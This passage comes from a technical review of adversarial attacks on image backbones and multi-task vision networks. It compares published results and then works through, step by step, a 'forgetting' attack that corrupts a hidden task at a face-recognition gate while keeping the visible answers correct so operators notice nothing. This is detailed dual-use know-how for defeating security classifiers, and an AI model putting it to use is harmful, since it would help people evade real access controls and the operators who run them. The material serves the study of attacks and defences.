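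The choice of layer mattered a great deal. When Pulfer and colleagues attacked the class token in the last of 12 layers, classification accuracy fell to 7.5 per cent, but when they attacked it in the sixth layer, accuracy stayed at 91.1 per cent. Dispersion reduction, by contrast, had worked best in the middle of the network. The attacks' different purposes may explain this. Lu and colleagues needed features that other networks would share, while Pulfer and colleagues had the exact backbone and could target the layer that the heads use. Pulfer and colleagues do not explain why attacking the middle layers was less effective.

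### Attention and embeddings

A vision transformer also computes attention weights, which determine how much each patch contributes to the features of every other patch. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) attacks these weights with an attention loss, which multiplies each weight on the clean image by the corresponding weight on the perturbed image and adds up the products. Because the weights used to compute each patch's features sum to one, making this total small shifts attention from patches that had large weights on the clean image to patches that had small ones.

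A second loss measures the distance between the clean and perturbed embeddings, the feature vectors that the backbone passes on. The combined attack adds the two losses and rebalances them at every step. As printed, the attack minimises the sum, which would pull the embeddings together. This looks like a sign error in the paper, since the surrounding text describes the goal as moving the embedding away from the original.

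The table shows which version harmed each kind of task most. The budget was 2 for classification and retrieval and 8 for the rest.

| Task and measure | Clean | Attention only | Embedding only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, successful attacks | – | 86.4% | 97.9% | 98.4% |
| Finding an image's caption, correct one missing from the top ten | – | 74.8% | 97.4% | 97.7% |
| Captioning, CIDEr (lower means more harm) | 1.291 | 0.079 | 0.194 | 0.072 |
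| Segmentation, overlap (lower means more harm) | 0.450 | 0.010 | 0.044 | 0.009 |
| Depth estimation, error (higher means more harm) | 0.46 | 1.35 | 1.07 | 1.34 |

Attacking the embedding does more harm to tasks that depend on the image's overall content, such as classification and retrieval. Attacking attention does more harm to captioning, segmentation and depth estimation, which Silva and colleagues attribute to these tasks' need for spatial relations. Both variants still did substantial harm to every task. Even where the attention attack was weaker, it succeeded on about three-quarters of the images or more.

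The attacker therefore has some influence over which kind of task the attack harms most, without using any head or label. This wouldn't help much at the gate, because identity, smiling and lipstick all depend on the overall content of a face. ResNet-18 also has no attention layers to attack.

### One perturbation for every image

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each image, so the attacker must have the image in advance. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that works on many images. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvEncoder, an early method for creating universal perturbations against pre-trained backbones. The attacker needs the backbone, but doesn't need its training images or any knowledge of the tasks that use it.

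A second neural network, the generator, turns a fixed input of random noise into the pattern. Its training loss has three terms:

- The first pushes the features of the altered image away from those of the clean one.
- The second rewards changes to fine texture, because image networks rely heavily on texture.
- The third keeps the pattern faint.

The second term is there because moving the features does not always make a head misclassify the image. Zhou and colleagues found that even a large perturbation might only move the image within the region of its own class.

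The experiments covered 14 methods of training a backbone without labels, all with a ResNet-18, and four datasets for the later task. With ε = 10, the average success rate for each backbone across the settings ranged from 61 to 88 per cent. In a direct comparison on six backbones, the method succeeded on 53 to 62 per cent of images, usually a few percentage points more than the best earlier universal perturbation. A visible patch covering 3 per cent of the image succeeded on 82 to 91 per cent in the same comparison.

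Universality makes the attack more practical at the gate. A visitor can't run PGD on a frame the camera hasn't taken yet, but could carry a patch printed at home. Zhou and colleagues note that patches are better suited to physical attacks, but in their tests they inserted the patch digitally, always in the bottom right corner.

### Pulling the features towards a chosen image

A task-agnostic attack usually can't determine what the wrong answer will be. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) got round this by choosing a "threat image" x_t and giving every other image the same features:

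minimise 2 · ‖B(x + δ) − B(x_t)‖₂ + ‖δ‖₂

If the two feature vectors match, every head must give the same output for x + δ as for x_t, so the attacker does not need to know what the heads do. A generator computes a separate δ for each image, and the second term keeps δ small.

Lei and colleagues measured how often a classifier gave the altered image the same label as the threat image. They used ten backbones, again with the ResNet-18 architecture, and three collections of small photographs with ten classes each. When both the generator and the classifier used CIFAR10, the average rate was effectively 100 per cent. When the attacker trained on CIFAR10 but the classifier handled the animal photographs of ANIMALS10, the average fell to 60.8 per cent, ranging from 21 to 98 per cent across backbones. When the attacker trained on animal photographs too, the average was 97.7 per cent. The attacker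 therefore benefits from training on images similar to the classifier's, but does not need labels for them.

Steering also requires a separate perturbation for each image. Optimising one shared pattern instead reduced the average success rate on the animal photographs from almost 100 per cent to 9 per cent. Raising the weight on the feature term from 2 to 5 increased success in some cases but made the perturbations noticeable.

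These results, like those of Zhou and colleagues, show that an attack with a suitable objective can greatly change the features of a ResNet-18. The difficulty that Naseer and colleagues had with ResNets therefore does not mean that ResNets generally resist such attacks.

On CIFAR10, the attack left classification accuracy at 10.2 per cent, about what a classifier would achieve on ten equally common classes by always giving the same answer. A visitor who wears lipstick could make the lipstick answer wrong, rather than just constant, by choosing a threat image of someone who doesn't, but would need to know what the hidden task was. The gate would also identify the visitor as the person in the threat image.

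### When the owner has changed the backbone

All these attacks are strongest when the attacker has the exact backbone. Pulfer and colleagues tested what happens when the owner has fine-tuned it. They computed perturbations on three public backbones and applied them to versions fine-tuned for classification.

Without fine-tuning, accuracy under attack was between 0.2 and 9.9 per cent. After LoRA, a lightweight method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small additions to them, it was only 10 to 16 per cent. After full fine-tuning, it was 85 to 92 per cent, so the attack had lost most of its effect.

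Lei and colleagues found the opposite. Their attack still succeeded on 84 to 100 per cent of images on average against six backbones that they had fine-tuned together with the heads. Zhou and colleagues also report that AdvEncoder still works after full fine-tuning. Lei and colleagues explain that fine-tuning changes a well-trained backbone very little. That may be true of their experiment, which used the small STL10 dataset, but Pulfer and colleagues fine-tuned on the far larger ImageNet, which probably changed the parameters more. The perturbations also differed, so the experiments do not isolate the cause of the different results. An attacker who has only the public backbone can't tell how much the operator's version differs from it.

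### Why the visible tasks fail as well

As before, a change d in the features moves a linear head's score by w · d. NRDM makes d large without regard to its direction relative to any head's weights. It therefore doesn't target the lipstick score over the smiling score, and a large d will usually change both.

The cosine attack is the clearest example. If it succeeded completely, it would turn B(x) − μ into its exact opposite, and every linear head's score would move to the other side of that head's average. If the threshold between "yes" and "no" is at the average, every answer would flip. This can make performance on a yes-or-no task worse than guessing, which flattening the features generally can't, but it harms the smiling task as much as the lipstick task. When Pulfer and colleagues attacked the class token in the last layer, they reached a cosine of −0.8, close to the −1 of complete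 reversal.

An attacker with access to the visible heads could reduce the budget until the gate recognises the visitor again, but this also weakens the attack on the hidden task. Which task fails first depends on how close each score is to its threshold. With features of 3 and 1, the smiling feature is 1 above its threshold and the lipstick feature is 0.5 above, so if both fall at the same rate, the lipstick answer changes first. The order would be reversed for a visitor with a fainter smile and brighter lipstick, and the attacker can see only the smiling score.

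## Harming one task while sparing the others

An attacker can spare the visible tasks by shrinking the budget until they recover, but this is crude. An attacker who has the visible heads and labels can instead calculate how each pixel affects the visible tasks' predictions and avoid changes that would spoil them. An attacker who also has the target task's head and labels should do at least as well as one without them, so that case is a useful starting point for seeing how well this approach can work at best.

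### Holding the other losses down

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy Multi-Task Adversarial Attacks*, treat selectivity as a constrained maximisation. If t is the target task, the attacker tries to

maximise L_t(x + δ), subject to L_i(x + δ) ≤ L_i(x) for every other task i

with δ within the budget. At the gate, this means making the lipstick loss as large as possible without letting the identity or smiling loss rise above its value on the clean photograph. The condition is stricter than asking for correct answers. If the smiling head gave the right answer a probability of 95 per cent before the attack, it must give it at least 95 per cent afterwards.

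Several constraints of this kind are difficult to enforce directly, so Guo and colleagues replace them with a weighted sum:

maximise w_1 L_1(x + δ) + … + w_m L_m(x + δ)

The target's weight is positive and the others are negative, so each PGD step raises the target's loss and lowers the rest. If the negative weights are too small, the visible tasks still suffer. If they are too large, the attacker uses up the budget improving tasks that were already working. Finding good weights by hand takes many trials, so the researchers' automated method, SMTA², adjusts them during the attack:

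1. Take one PGD step on the weighted sum.
2. For each visible task, subtract the loss on the clean image from the current loss.
3. Multiply the difference by a step size λ_i and subtract the result from the weight w_i.
4. If the current loss is no higher than the clean one, multiply λ_i by a fixed factor α, so that the weight settles down.
5. Return to step 1.

Suppose the smiling loss is 0.30 on the clean photograph, its weight is −1 and λ is 2. If a step raises the loss to 0.50, the weight becomes −1 − 2 × 0.20 = −1.4, and smiling counts for more in the next step. If that step lowers the loss to 0.25, the weight rises to −1.3 and λ shrinks.

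### Results on indoor and street scenes

Guo and colleagues tested the method on networks whose tasks share the whole backbone. The first dataset, NYUv2, contains indoor scenes with three tasks, which are labelling the regions of the image (segmentation), estimating depth, and estimating which way surfaces face. The table gives results for a budget of 4/255. Pixel values in these experiments run from −1 to 1, so this budget equals a change of 2 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Segmentation is measured by an overlap score (mIoU), where higher is better, and the other two tasks are measured by error, where lower is better.

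| Attack on NYUv2 | Segmentation (mIoU) | Depth error | Surface angle error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.56 | 40.57 | 23.41 |
| Ordinary, on segmentation | 17.04 | 63.80 | 30.97 |
| Selective, on segmentation | 18.33 | 37.45 | 23.31 |
| Ordinary, on depth | 24.15 | 167.40 | 34.39 |
| Selective, on depth | 47.67 | 168.69 | 23.36 |
| Ordinary, on surface angles | 28.88 | 71.44 | 53.88 |
| Selective, on surface angles | 46.98 | 39.58 | 53.87 |

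At this budget, the selective attack damaged segmentation nearly as much as the ordinary one, and the depth estimates became slightly better than on clean images. They can improve because the attack uses the correct labels to lower the losses of the visible tasks. The difference between the attacks was clearer at twice the budget, where the selective attack did less damage, leaving segmentation at 12.32 compared with 10.11 for the ordinary attack.

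On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, an ordinary attack on segmentation reduced the segmentation score from 54.20 to 20.48. It also reduced the score for labelling the parts of objects from 51.82 to 35.01, and raised the error in disparity, a measure related to depth, from 81.51 to 119.67. The automated selective attack reduced the segmentation score further, to 17.08, but left the part-labelling score at 52.77 and the disparity error at 81.21.

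The selective attack damaged its target more than the ordinary attack did on all three Cityscapes tasks at all three budgets. This is odd, because every perturbation open to the selective attacker is also open to the ordinary one, so the best ordinary attack can't be weaker. Ordinary PGD must have stopped short of the best perturbation, although a mismatch between the loss it maximises and the score in the table may explain part of the gap. When Guo and colleagues limited the overall length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel, the ordinary attack did more damage, as expected, raising the disparity error to 921.67, compared with 607.56 for the selective attack. The near-equal results on NYUv2 may therefore also understate how much damage an attacker gives up by sparing the other tasks.

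The researchers repeated the tests on networks trained on perturbed images, a method called adversarial training. The next table shows the target task's score under each attack, again at 4/255.

| Target task | Clean, as printed for both networks | Undefended: ordinary / selective | Adversarially trained: ordinary / selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYUv2 segmentation | 46.56 | 17.04 / 18.33 | 27.37 / 30.99 |
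| NYUv2 depth error | 40.57 | 167.40 / 168.69 | 63.36 / 61.50 |
| NYUv2 surface angle error | 23.41 | 53.88 / 53.87 | 32.59 / 30.73 |
| Cityscapes segmentation | 54.20 | 20.48 / 17.08 | 30.98 / 31.22 |
| Cityscapes object parts | 51.82 | 21.69 / 18.19 | 34.78 / 31.16 |
| Cityscapes disparity error | 81.51 | 490.15 / 644.12 | 112.85 / 114.18 |

Adversarial training reduced the damage, but the selective attack still harmed its target task. However, the paper reports the same six clean scores, to two decimal places, for the adversarially trained networks and the undefended ones, without explanation. Adversarial training changes a network's parameters and usually lowers its accuracy on clean images somewhat, so the researchers most likely carried the row over from the earlier tables.

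If so, the tables don't show how much damage the attacks did to the trained networks, or whether the other tasks kept their own clean performance. Another entry looks like a misprint. In a supplementary test with a closely related attack, the selective attack on depth at 8/255 reportedly left the depth error at 38.82, lower than on clean images, although half that budget had raised it to 62.32. The results for undefended networks are more reliable.

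### Separate classifiers for the same face

A person who posts a photograph online may face several classifiers run by different companies, and may want to fool only some of them. Belavadi, Kantarcioglu and colleagues studied this case in *Attack Some while Protecting Others* (2023). They trained four separate networks on CelebA to predict gender, glasses, age and attractiveness. Their attacker has the parameters of all four.

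The attack maximises the loss of the targeted classifiers on the correct labels and the loss of the protected classifiers on flipped labels. On a yes-or-no question, a classifier with a large loss on the wrong answer is confident in the right one, so maximising the second loss has much the same effect as Guo and colleagues' negative weights. The table shows percentage accuracy on 993 photographs, with the change to each pixel limited.

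| Attack | Gender | Glasses | Age | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8 | 98.7 | 85.7 | 81.8 |
| Ordinary PGD on gender | 0 | 50.5 | 40.8 | 35.7 |
| Gender, protecting glasses | 0 | 82.3 | 41.4 | 52.1 |
| Gender, protecting the other three | 0 | 96.7 | 89.5 | 71.2 |
| Glasses, protecting gender and age | 97.3 | 7.2 | 99.7 | 74.8 |
| Glasses and attractiveness, protecting gender and age | 99.3 | 46.9 | 99.5 | 47.8 |

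Protection worked only for the classifiers the attacker chose to protect. When the attacker targeted gender and protected glasses, the age classifier, which was in neither group, did about as badly as under ordinary PGD. A hidden task might be damaged in the same way, since the attacker can't choose to protect it. But the damage to age was a side effect of attacking gender, so this wouldn't work for an attacker who wants to spare every visible task.

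The last row shows a conflict between the two aims. Protecting gender and age worked almost perfectly, but the attacks on glasses and attractiveness lowered accuracy only to about 47 per cent. The attack on glasses had been far stronger when glasses was the only task targeted.

Belavadi and colleagues normally weighted attack and protection equally, but they also tried other weights on UTKFace, another collection of face photographs. When they attacked age and protected gender, age accuracy was 49.1 per cent with 80 per cent of the weight on protection and 11.3 per cent with 80 per cent on the attack. Gender accuracy was about 96 per cent either way. When they attacked gender and protected age, heavy protection worked much better. Gender accuracy was about 5 per cent in both cases, but age accuracy was 93.4 per cent with heavy protection and 52.8 per cent without it. No fixed setting suits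 every pair of tasks, which is a reason to adjust the weights during the attack, as SMTA² does.

These classifiers share no backbone, so each can rely on its own features, which probably makes them easier to attack separately than heads that all use the same feature vector. Guo and colleagues' experiments are closer to the gate in this respect, although each of their tasks labels or measures every part of a scene, while the gate gives one answer per face.

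### Removing the part of a step that harms other tasks

The terms in a weighted sum of losses can work against each other. *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks* (Mahmood and Elhamifar, 2024) reports this problem in networks that decide which of many labels apply to an image. Such a network resembles a multi-task network with one yes-or-no task per label. The gradient of a loss added to keep the other labels fixed often pointed almost directly against the gradient of the attack, so the two largely cancelled. The problem grew worse with more labels, and one of the paper's datasets has 9,600.

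Their alternative removes the harmful part of each step. Let g be the gradient, with respect to the pixels, of the combined loss on all the labels to be spared. For any proposed change e, the attacker uses

e − g · (g · e) / ‖g‖²

The remainder is at right angles to g, so a small step along it barely changes the combined loss. But PGD uses only the signs of the step, and taking signs can break the right angle. If g is (1, 2), a change of (2, −1) is at right angles to it, but its signs, (1, −1), are not. Mahmood and Elhamifar therefore take the signs of the attack gradient first, then remove the harmful part, then rescale the result so that the largest pixel change equals the budget.

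The benefit was clear on NUS-WIDE, a set of web photographs with 116 labels, when the attacker wanted to flip one label in the ML-Decoder network. The budget was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.6 on one from 0 to 255.

| Method | Attacks that flip the target label | Unrelated labels flipped as well |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 98.8% | 4.1% |
| Added loss for the other labels | 73.6% | 1.0% |
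| Removing the harmful part | 95.1% | 1.1% |
| Linear programming | 13.3% | 0.0% |

The fourth method treats the network as approximately linear and looks for a perturbation that meets a condition for every label. When it found one, it left the other labels almost entirely unchanged, but Mahmood and Elhamifar note that such a perturbation may not exist. On Pascal VOC, a dataset with 35 labels, the first three methods each flipped a single target label in at least 99 per cent of cases, so the choice between them matters mainly when there are many labels to protect.

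The third method's advantage may come partly from also flipping labels that are logically tied to the target, such as "car" when the target is "vehicle", so it doesn't have to keep them unchanged. It also protects only the combined loss of the remaining labels, so one label's loss can rise if another's falls by the same amount. That would not satisfy an attacker who needs every visible task to work.

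All these attacks recompute the perturbation for each image. Universal perturbations avoid this, but Mahmood (2025) points out in *Compositional Targeted Multi Label Universal Perturbations* that learning a separate pattern for every combination of labels to change or keep takes exponentially many patterns. Five yes-or-no labels already give 32 combinations.

An attacker on a hidden task can reuse only half of this method. The attacker can compute the visible tasks' losses and their gradients, which require only the visible heads and labels, but not the gradient of the hidden task's loss. Zhe and colleagues add a penalty based on the visible losses to the amplified version of their attack.

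### How much room linear heads leave

With linear heads, it is possible to calculate how much that missing gradient matters. Suppose a network has five yes-or-no tasks, as in Zhe and colleagues' experiments on CelebA, and each head computes a single score. The final feature vector of a ResNet-18 has 512 numbers. If w_1 to w_4 are the weights of the four visible heads, a change d in the features leaves all four visible scores exactly as they were when

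w_1 · d = 0, w_2 · d = 0, w_3 · d = 0 and w_4 · d = 0

Each equation removes at most one dimension from the space of possible changes, so at least 508 of the 512 remain. The features can move any distance within this space without changing any visible answer.

An attacker who knew the hidden head's weights, w_h, could easily find a useful direction. These weights are the sum of p, a linear combination of the visible weights, and u, which is at right angles to all of them. If a change d leaves the visible scores unchanged, p · d is zero, so the hidden score changes by u · d. The most efficient such change is along u, towards the hidden head's threshold.

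Without the hidden head, the attacker doesn't know u. Take the favourable case in which the hidden head has no overlap with the visible ones, so that p is zero and w_h lies entirely in the 508-dimensional space. If the attacker picks a direction in that space at random, the expected absolute cosine between it and w_h is approximately

√(2 / (π × 508)) ≈ 0.035

A random step therefore moves the hidden score about one twenty-eighth as far, on average, as a step of the same length in the best direction. Suppose the hidden weights have length 1 and the lipstick score is 2 above its threshold. An attacker who knows the head must move the features a distance of 2. An attacker who moves in a random direction with a typical cosine must move them about 56, and half the time the score will rise instead of falling.

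Many perturbation directions spare the visible tasks, but almost none of them harm the hidden one. An attacker who can't see the hidden head therefore needs some way to find a direction that does. Adding protection for the visible heads to a task-agnostic attack such as NRDM doesn't provide one.

The figure of 0.035 applies to an attacker with no information. In a real network, the features of different photographs vary much more in some directions than in others, and a trained head probably relies on directions in which they vary. An attacker can measure this variation on unlabelled images. If only 20 of the spared directions mattered, and the hidden head lay among them, the expected absolute cosine would be about 0.18, which is five times as large but still a poor guide.

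The attacker also has to change the features indirectly, by changing pixels. Even a small image has far more pixel values than the 512 features, so the attacker can normally move the features a small distance in any direction. But some directions require much larger pixel changes than others, and the attacker may reach the limit on pixel changes before the hidden task's answer changes. The calculation identifies feature changes that would be harmless to the visible tasks, but the attacker may not be able to produce them.

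A head with more possible answers can also add more equations. Only the differences between a head's scores affect its answer, so a head with C answers adds up to C − 1 equations. A yes-or-no head adds one, even if it has two outputs. An identity head that distinguishes 1,000 employees could add 999, which is more than the number of features, and may leave no direction in which all its score differences stay the same. The visitor only needs the correct name to keep the highest score, but one identity task can still restrict the attack far more than four facial attributes.

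Belavadi and colleagues use this looser requirement for linear classifiers. Each targeted score must cross its threshold, and each protected score may move but must stay on the correct side. These conditions are linear inequalities, so with a suitable measure of size, linear programming can find the smallest perturbation that satisfies them all, if one exists. In a test on handwritten digits, they attacked two classifiers, one for digits of five or more and one for zeros, while protecting a third that detects even numbers. Accuracy on the first fell from 88.5 per cent to below 20 per cent, the second no longer recognised any zeros, and the protected classifier improved slightly.

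### Correlated tasks

A selective attack is harder when the target task overlaps with a visible one. Belavadi and colleagues say that such an attack is impossible if the classifiers are "strictly coupled", and that protection also fails when all the features important to the attacked classifiers are important to a protected one. For linear heads, the second condition is too pessimistic, because selectivity depends on the angle between the weight vectors. For example, heads with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) use the same two features, but changing those features by (1, −1) leaves the first score unchanged and raises the second by 2.

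For example, most people who wear lipstick in celebrity photographs are women, so a lipstick head can improve its accuracy by also using features that indicate gender. Suppose the visible gender head has weights (1, 0) and answers "woman" above zero, while the hidden lipstick head has weights (0.8, 0.6) and answers "yes" above zero. A visitor's features are (1, 1), so the gender score is 1 and the lipstick score is 1.4. The table compares three ways to lower the lipstick score to zero, where any further decrease flips the answer. The numbers are invented for illustration.

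| Approach | Change in features | Distance moved | Gender score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore gender | (−1.12, −0.84) | 1.40 | −0.12 |
| Let the gender score fall to 0.5 | (−0.50, −1.67) | 1.74 | 0.50 |
| Keep the gender score fixed | (0, −2.33) | 2.33 | 1.00 |

The smallest change that flips the hidden answer also flips the gender answer. Keeping the gender score fixed takes a change 1.67 times as large, because the attacker can use only the second feature. If c is the cosine between the hidden weights and the weights of one visible head, keeping that head's score fixed multiplies the required change by 1/√(1 − c²). The factor is 1.67 for a cosine of 0.8, 2.3 for 0.9 and 7.1 for 0.99. At a cosine of 1, no feature change can move one score without moving the other. Letting the gender score move without crossing its threshold takes a smaller change, as the middle row shows, but how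 much smaller depends on how clear the original gender answer was.

Several weak overlaps can restrict the attacker as much as one strong one. If four visible heads are at right angles to each other and each has a cosine of 0.45 with the hidden head, the squared cosines add up to 0.81, the same as for a single head with a cosine of 0.9. In both cases, the attacker has to move the features 2.3 times as far as with no overlap.

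Two tasks can have correlated labels without their heads having similar weights. A lipstick head could rely only on the colour of the lips, and its predictions would still match the gender head's on most photographs. The attacker could then change one head's prediction fairly easily without changing the other's. But nothing in training stops the lipstick head from using gender if gender helps it predict lipstick. Mahmood and Elhamifar suspect that learned correlations of this kind cause the opposing gradients in their experiments.

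When the gender and lipstick tasks overlap, an attacker who can't see the lipstick head can attack gender and will probably harm lipstick too. But the attacker must then either damage gender or protect it and lose most of the effect on lipstick. If the tasks share nothing, protecting gender doesn't weaken the attack, but the gender head doesn't help the attacker target lipstick.

A selective attack on correlated tasks may attract attention even if it succeeds. Mahmood and Elhamifar point out that an operator can detect an attack when a network labels an image "car" but not "vehicle". At the gate, a single answer altered to show a woman without lipstick would look normal, because many women don't wear it. A long run of men with lipstick would look suspicious, but an operator who checked only the accuracy of the gender estimates would find nothing wrong.

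## The forgetting attack, step by step

An attacker who can't see the lipstick head doesn't know which way to move the features. Zhe and colleagues get this direction from a copy of the backbone that has forgotten some of the hidden task. Their plain attack, CF (for catastrophic forgetting), makes the original backbone produce the copy's features. Their amplified attack, CF delta, pushes the features further in the same direction and adds a penalty for harming the visible tasks.

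### Training a copy to forget

The attacker copies the backbone B and fine-tunes the copy, B′, on images with labels for the visible tasks. Training starts from B's parameters and lowers the sum

L_1(H_1(B′(x)), y_1) + … + L_m(H_m(B′(x)), y_m)

where tasks 1 to m are the visible ones. At the gate, these are identity and smiling, so the sum has no lipstick term. The gate itself keeps running the original B, which the attacker never alters.

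Only the backbone changes during this training. The heads H_1 to H_m keep their original parameters, because the attacker will later have to deliver the copy's features to the gate's own heads. If the copy's heads could change too, they might compensate for drift in its features. For example, training could lower a smiling feature from 2 to −1 and the smiling head's threshold from 0 to −3. The copy would still recognise every smile, but the gate's head, with its threshold of 0, would classify −1 as "no". With the heads frozen, that drift would raise the smiling loss, so training discourages it. The resulting features should therefore still work with the gate's visible heads, at least for photographs like those in the attacker's collection.

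To train through a frozen head, the attacker needs the gradient of the head's loss with respect to the features, which requires the head's parameters. Zhe and colleagues also consider visible heads with black-box access, but their description of the method doesn't explain how the attacker would get the gradient in that case. This is a small obstacle for linear heads. With 512 features, a yes-or-no head has 512 weights and a constant, so an attacker who can see its raw scores for 513 sufficiently varied images can solve for all 513 parameters. An attacker who sees only the final answers can train a substitute head on B(x) with the visible labels.

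### Matching the copy's features

For each photograph x, the attacker runs the copy once and records B′(x). The plain attack then looks for a perturbation that brings the original backbone as close as possible to this vector:

minimise ‖B(x + δ) − B′(x)‖₂, with no pixel value changed by more than ε

The copy sees the clean photograph and the original sees the perturbed one. If the distance reached zero, every head at the gate, including the lipstick head, would receive exactly the features that the copy computes. With one correction, explained further on, the procedure is as follows:

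1. Fine-tune the copy B′ on the visible tasks, with the heads frozen. The attacker does this only once.
2. Compute B′(x) for the photograph and store it as the target.
3. Run the PGD loop from the clean photograph on the distance between B(x_t) and the target, subtracting the sign of the gradient in each round so that the distance falls.

Unlike NRDM, the forgetting attack doesn't need random noise to get started, since B(x) and B′(x) already differ unless the fine-tuning changed nothing.

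Zhe and colleagues set ε to 8 but give no value for the step size α or the number of rounds, so anyone repeating the experiments has to choose both. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio used α = 1 and the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε rounds in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), which is one possible starting point. With ε = 8, that gives 10 rounds, enough for a pixel value to reach the edge of the budget. But they were attacking a classification loss, and matching a whole feature vector may take more rounds.

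Earlier experiments in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2016) give some idea of how close a match is possible. The problem was nearly the same, with the features of a second photograph as the target. The tests covered more than 20,000 pairs of images on CaffeNet, an older image classifier. The altered images' features came close to the target but did not coincide with it. When each pixel value could change by at most 5, the features moved at least a fifth closer to the target in 99.9 per cent of pairs. With a limit of 10, the network gave the altered image the second photograph's label in 95 of 100 pairs.

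Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, imitated chosen feature vectors in a face-recognition network. Their method accepts any feature vector as a target, and they often used the average features of several photographs of one person. They tried to make each of twelve faces pass for about 2,620 other people. When they attacked the complete recognition network, between 41 and 45 of these attempts failed for each face. The method had up to 500 steps and no fixed limit on pixel changes, so an attacker restricted to ε = 8 could not count on such a high success rate.

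The forgetting attack also has a different kind of target. In Sabour and colleagues' experiments, the target features came from the second photograph, so at least one image was certain to produce them. B′(x) comes from a different network, and there may be no image for which B produces exactly that vector. But light fine-tuning leaves B′(x) close to B(x), so the features need to change only a little.

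### An exact match that changes nothing

A backbone with just two features is enough to show what happens to the answers. The smiling head, which is visible, reads the first feature, and the hidden lipstick head reads the second. Each answers "yes" when its feature is above zero. For a visitor who is smiling and wearing lipstick, the original and the copy give

B(x) = (2.0, 1.5)

B′(x) = (2.2, 1.2)

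Fine-tuning has slightly strengthened the smile signal and slightly weakened the lipstick signal. If the attacker solves the optimisation problem exactly, the perturbation matches the copy perfectly. The gate's smiling head then outputs 2.2 and its lipstick head outputs 1.2, so both still predict "yes" and the attack fails.

Even a perfect match can make the gate's lipstick answers no worse than the copy's features would. If the copy hasn't forgotten enough to get this visitor wrong, the plain attack won't make the gate get the visitor wrong either. Zhe and colleagues acknowledge that the attack is much weaker on tasks the network doesn't readily forget.

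### Amplifying the change

The amplified attack treats the copy's features as a direction to follow. The attacker computes the change that fine-tuning made,

Δ = B′(x) − B(x)

and multiplies it by a factor β. The new target is B(x) + βΔ, and the full objective is

minimise ‖B(x + δ) − (B(x) + βΔ)‖₂ + γ · L_visible(x + δ)

within the same budget. L_visible is the sum of the visible tasks' losses on the perturbed photograph, and γ sets how much it counts. With β = 1 and γ = 0, the penalty disappears and the target becomes B(x) + B′(x) − B(x), which is B′(x). The plain attack is therefore a special case of the amplified one.

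For the visitor above, Δ is (0.2, −0.3). If the attacker can reach the target exactly, the features become (2.0 + 0.2β, 1.5 − 0.3β):

| β | Features | Smiling (visible) | Lipstick (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, clean photograph | (2.0, 1.5) | Yes | Yes |
| 1, plain attack | (2.2, 1.2) | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | (2.8, 0.3) | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | (3.0, 0.0) | Yes | On the threshold |
| 6 | (3.2, −0.3) | Yes | No |
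| 10 | (4.0, −1.5) | Yes | No |

The lipstick answer flips once β exceeds 5. The attacker gets no sign of this because the smiling score keeps rising. Zhe and colleagues amplify Δ because they hypothesize that fine-tuning moves the features in a direction that harms the hidden task, even when it doesn't move them far enough to cause errors. If Δ points in a direction that doesn't harm the hidden task, a larger β only moves the features further that way.

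Amplification has a precedent in attacks that transfer from one network to another. In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019) started from an image that had been perturbed to fool one network. They measured how the perturbation had changed the features at a middle layer, then searched for a new perturbation that changed them further in the same direction. They point out that the budget limits how much the pixels can change but not how much the features can, so the features can move further without the image looking any different.

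In one test, Huang and colleagues computed perturbations on a ResNet-18 and applied them to DenseNet-121, which has a different design. One standard attack reduced DenseNet-121's accuracy to 35.1 per cent, and amplification lowered it further to 30.4 per cent. Amplifying a second attack, which had transferred poorly, lowered accuracy from 84.4 to 41.7 per cent. Huang and colleagues had the advantage of a direction from an attack on the task they wanted to harm, whereas Zhe and colleagues have to infer theirs from training on other tasks.

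### How far amplification can go

The attacker can set β to any number, but the pixel budget limits how far the features can move. Suppose the two features in the example can move a distance of at most 1.5. Δ is about 0.36 long, so they reach this limit when β is roughly 4.2. They stop at (2.8, 0.25), where the lipstick answer is still "yes", and raising β to 20 or 100 moves them no further.

Real backbones don't have such a neat limit, because some feature changes cost more pixel change than others. The effect of a very large β is still easy to work out. Let d = B(x + δ) − B(x) be the change that the attacker achieves. When βΔ is much longer than d,

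‖d − βΔ‖₂ ≈ β‖Δ‖₂ − d · Δ / ‖Δ‖₂

The attacker can't affect the first term on the right, so making the distance small means making d · Δ large by moving the features as far as possible along Δ. Huang and colleagues maximise the same kind of dot product. Once β is large enough for this approximation to hold, increasing it further barely changes the perturbation.

This objective rewards movement along Δ but barely penalizes movement perpendicular to it. According to *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023), feature changes from Huang and colleagues' method often stray from the intended direction. In one illustration, the attack was less effective than a smaller change exactly along the intended direction, even though the cosine between its feature change and that direction was about 0.90.

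At a cosine of 0.90, the features move nearly half as far sideways as they do forward. In the two-feature example, β = 6 should take them to (3.2, −0.3), but a sideways error of that size could leave them at (4.1, 0.3), where the lipstick answer is still "yes". A real backbone has hundreds of possible sideways directions, and movement in some of them will affect visible heads.

### When the visible answer flips too

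Fine-tuning may also weaken a visible task slightly. Let the copy give the same visitor features of (1.75, 1.2), so that Δ = (−0.25, −0.3). The copy still recognises the smile comfortably, so training had little reason to prevent the drop from 2.0 to 1.75. With β = 10, however, the target is

(2.0 − 2.5, 1.5 − 3.0) = (−0.5, −1.5)

and both answers flip to "no". The attacker has harmed the hidden task but has also given the operator a visible error.

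A smaller β would solve the problem for this visitor. The lipstick answer flips above 5 and the smiling answer above 8, so any β in between harms only the hidden task. But the attacker can see only the upper limit, and for some photographs no such β exists. For a visitor with a fainter smile, with features of (1.0, 1.5) and the same Δ, the smiling answer flips above 4, before the lipstick answer does.

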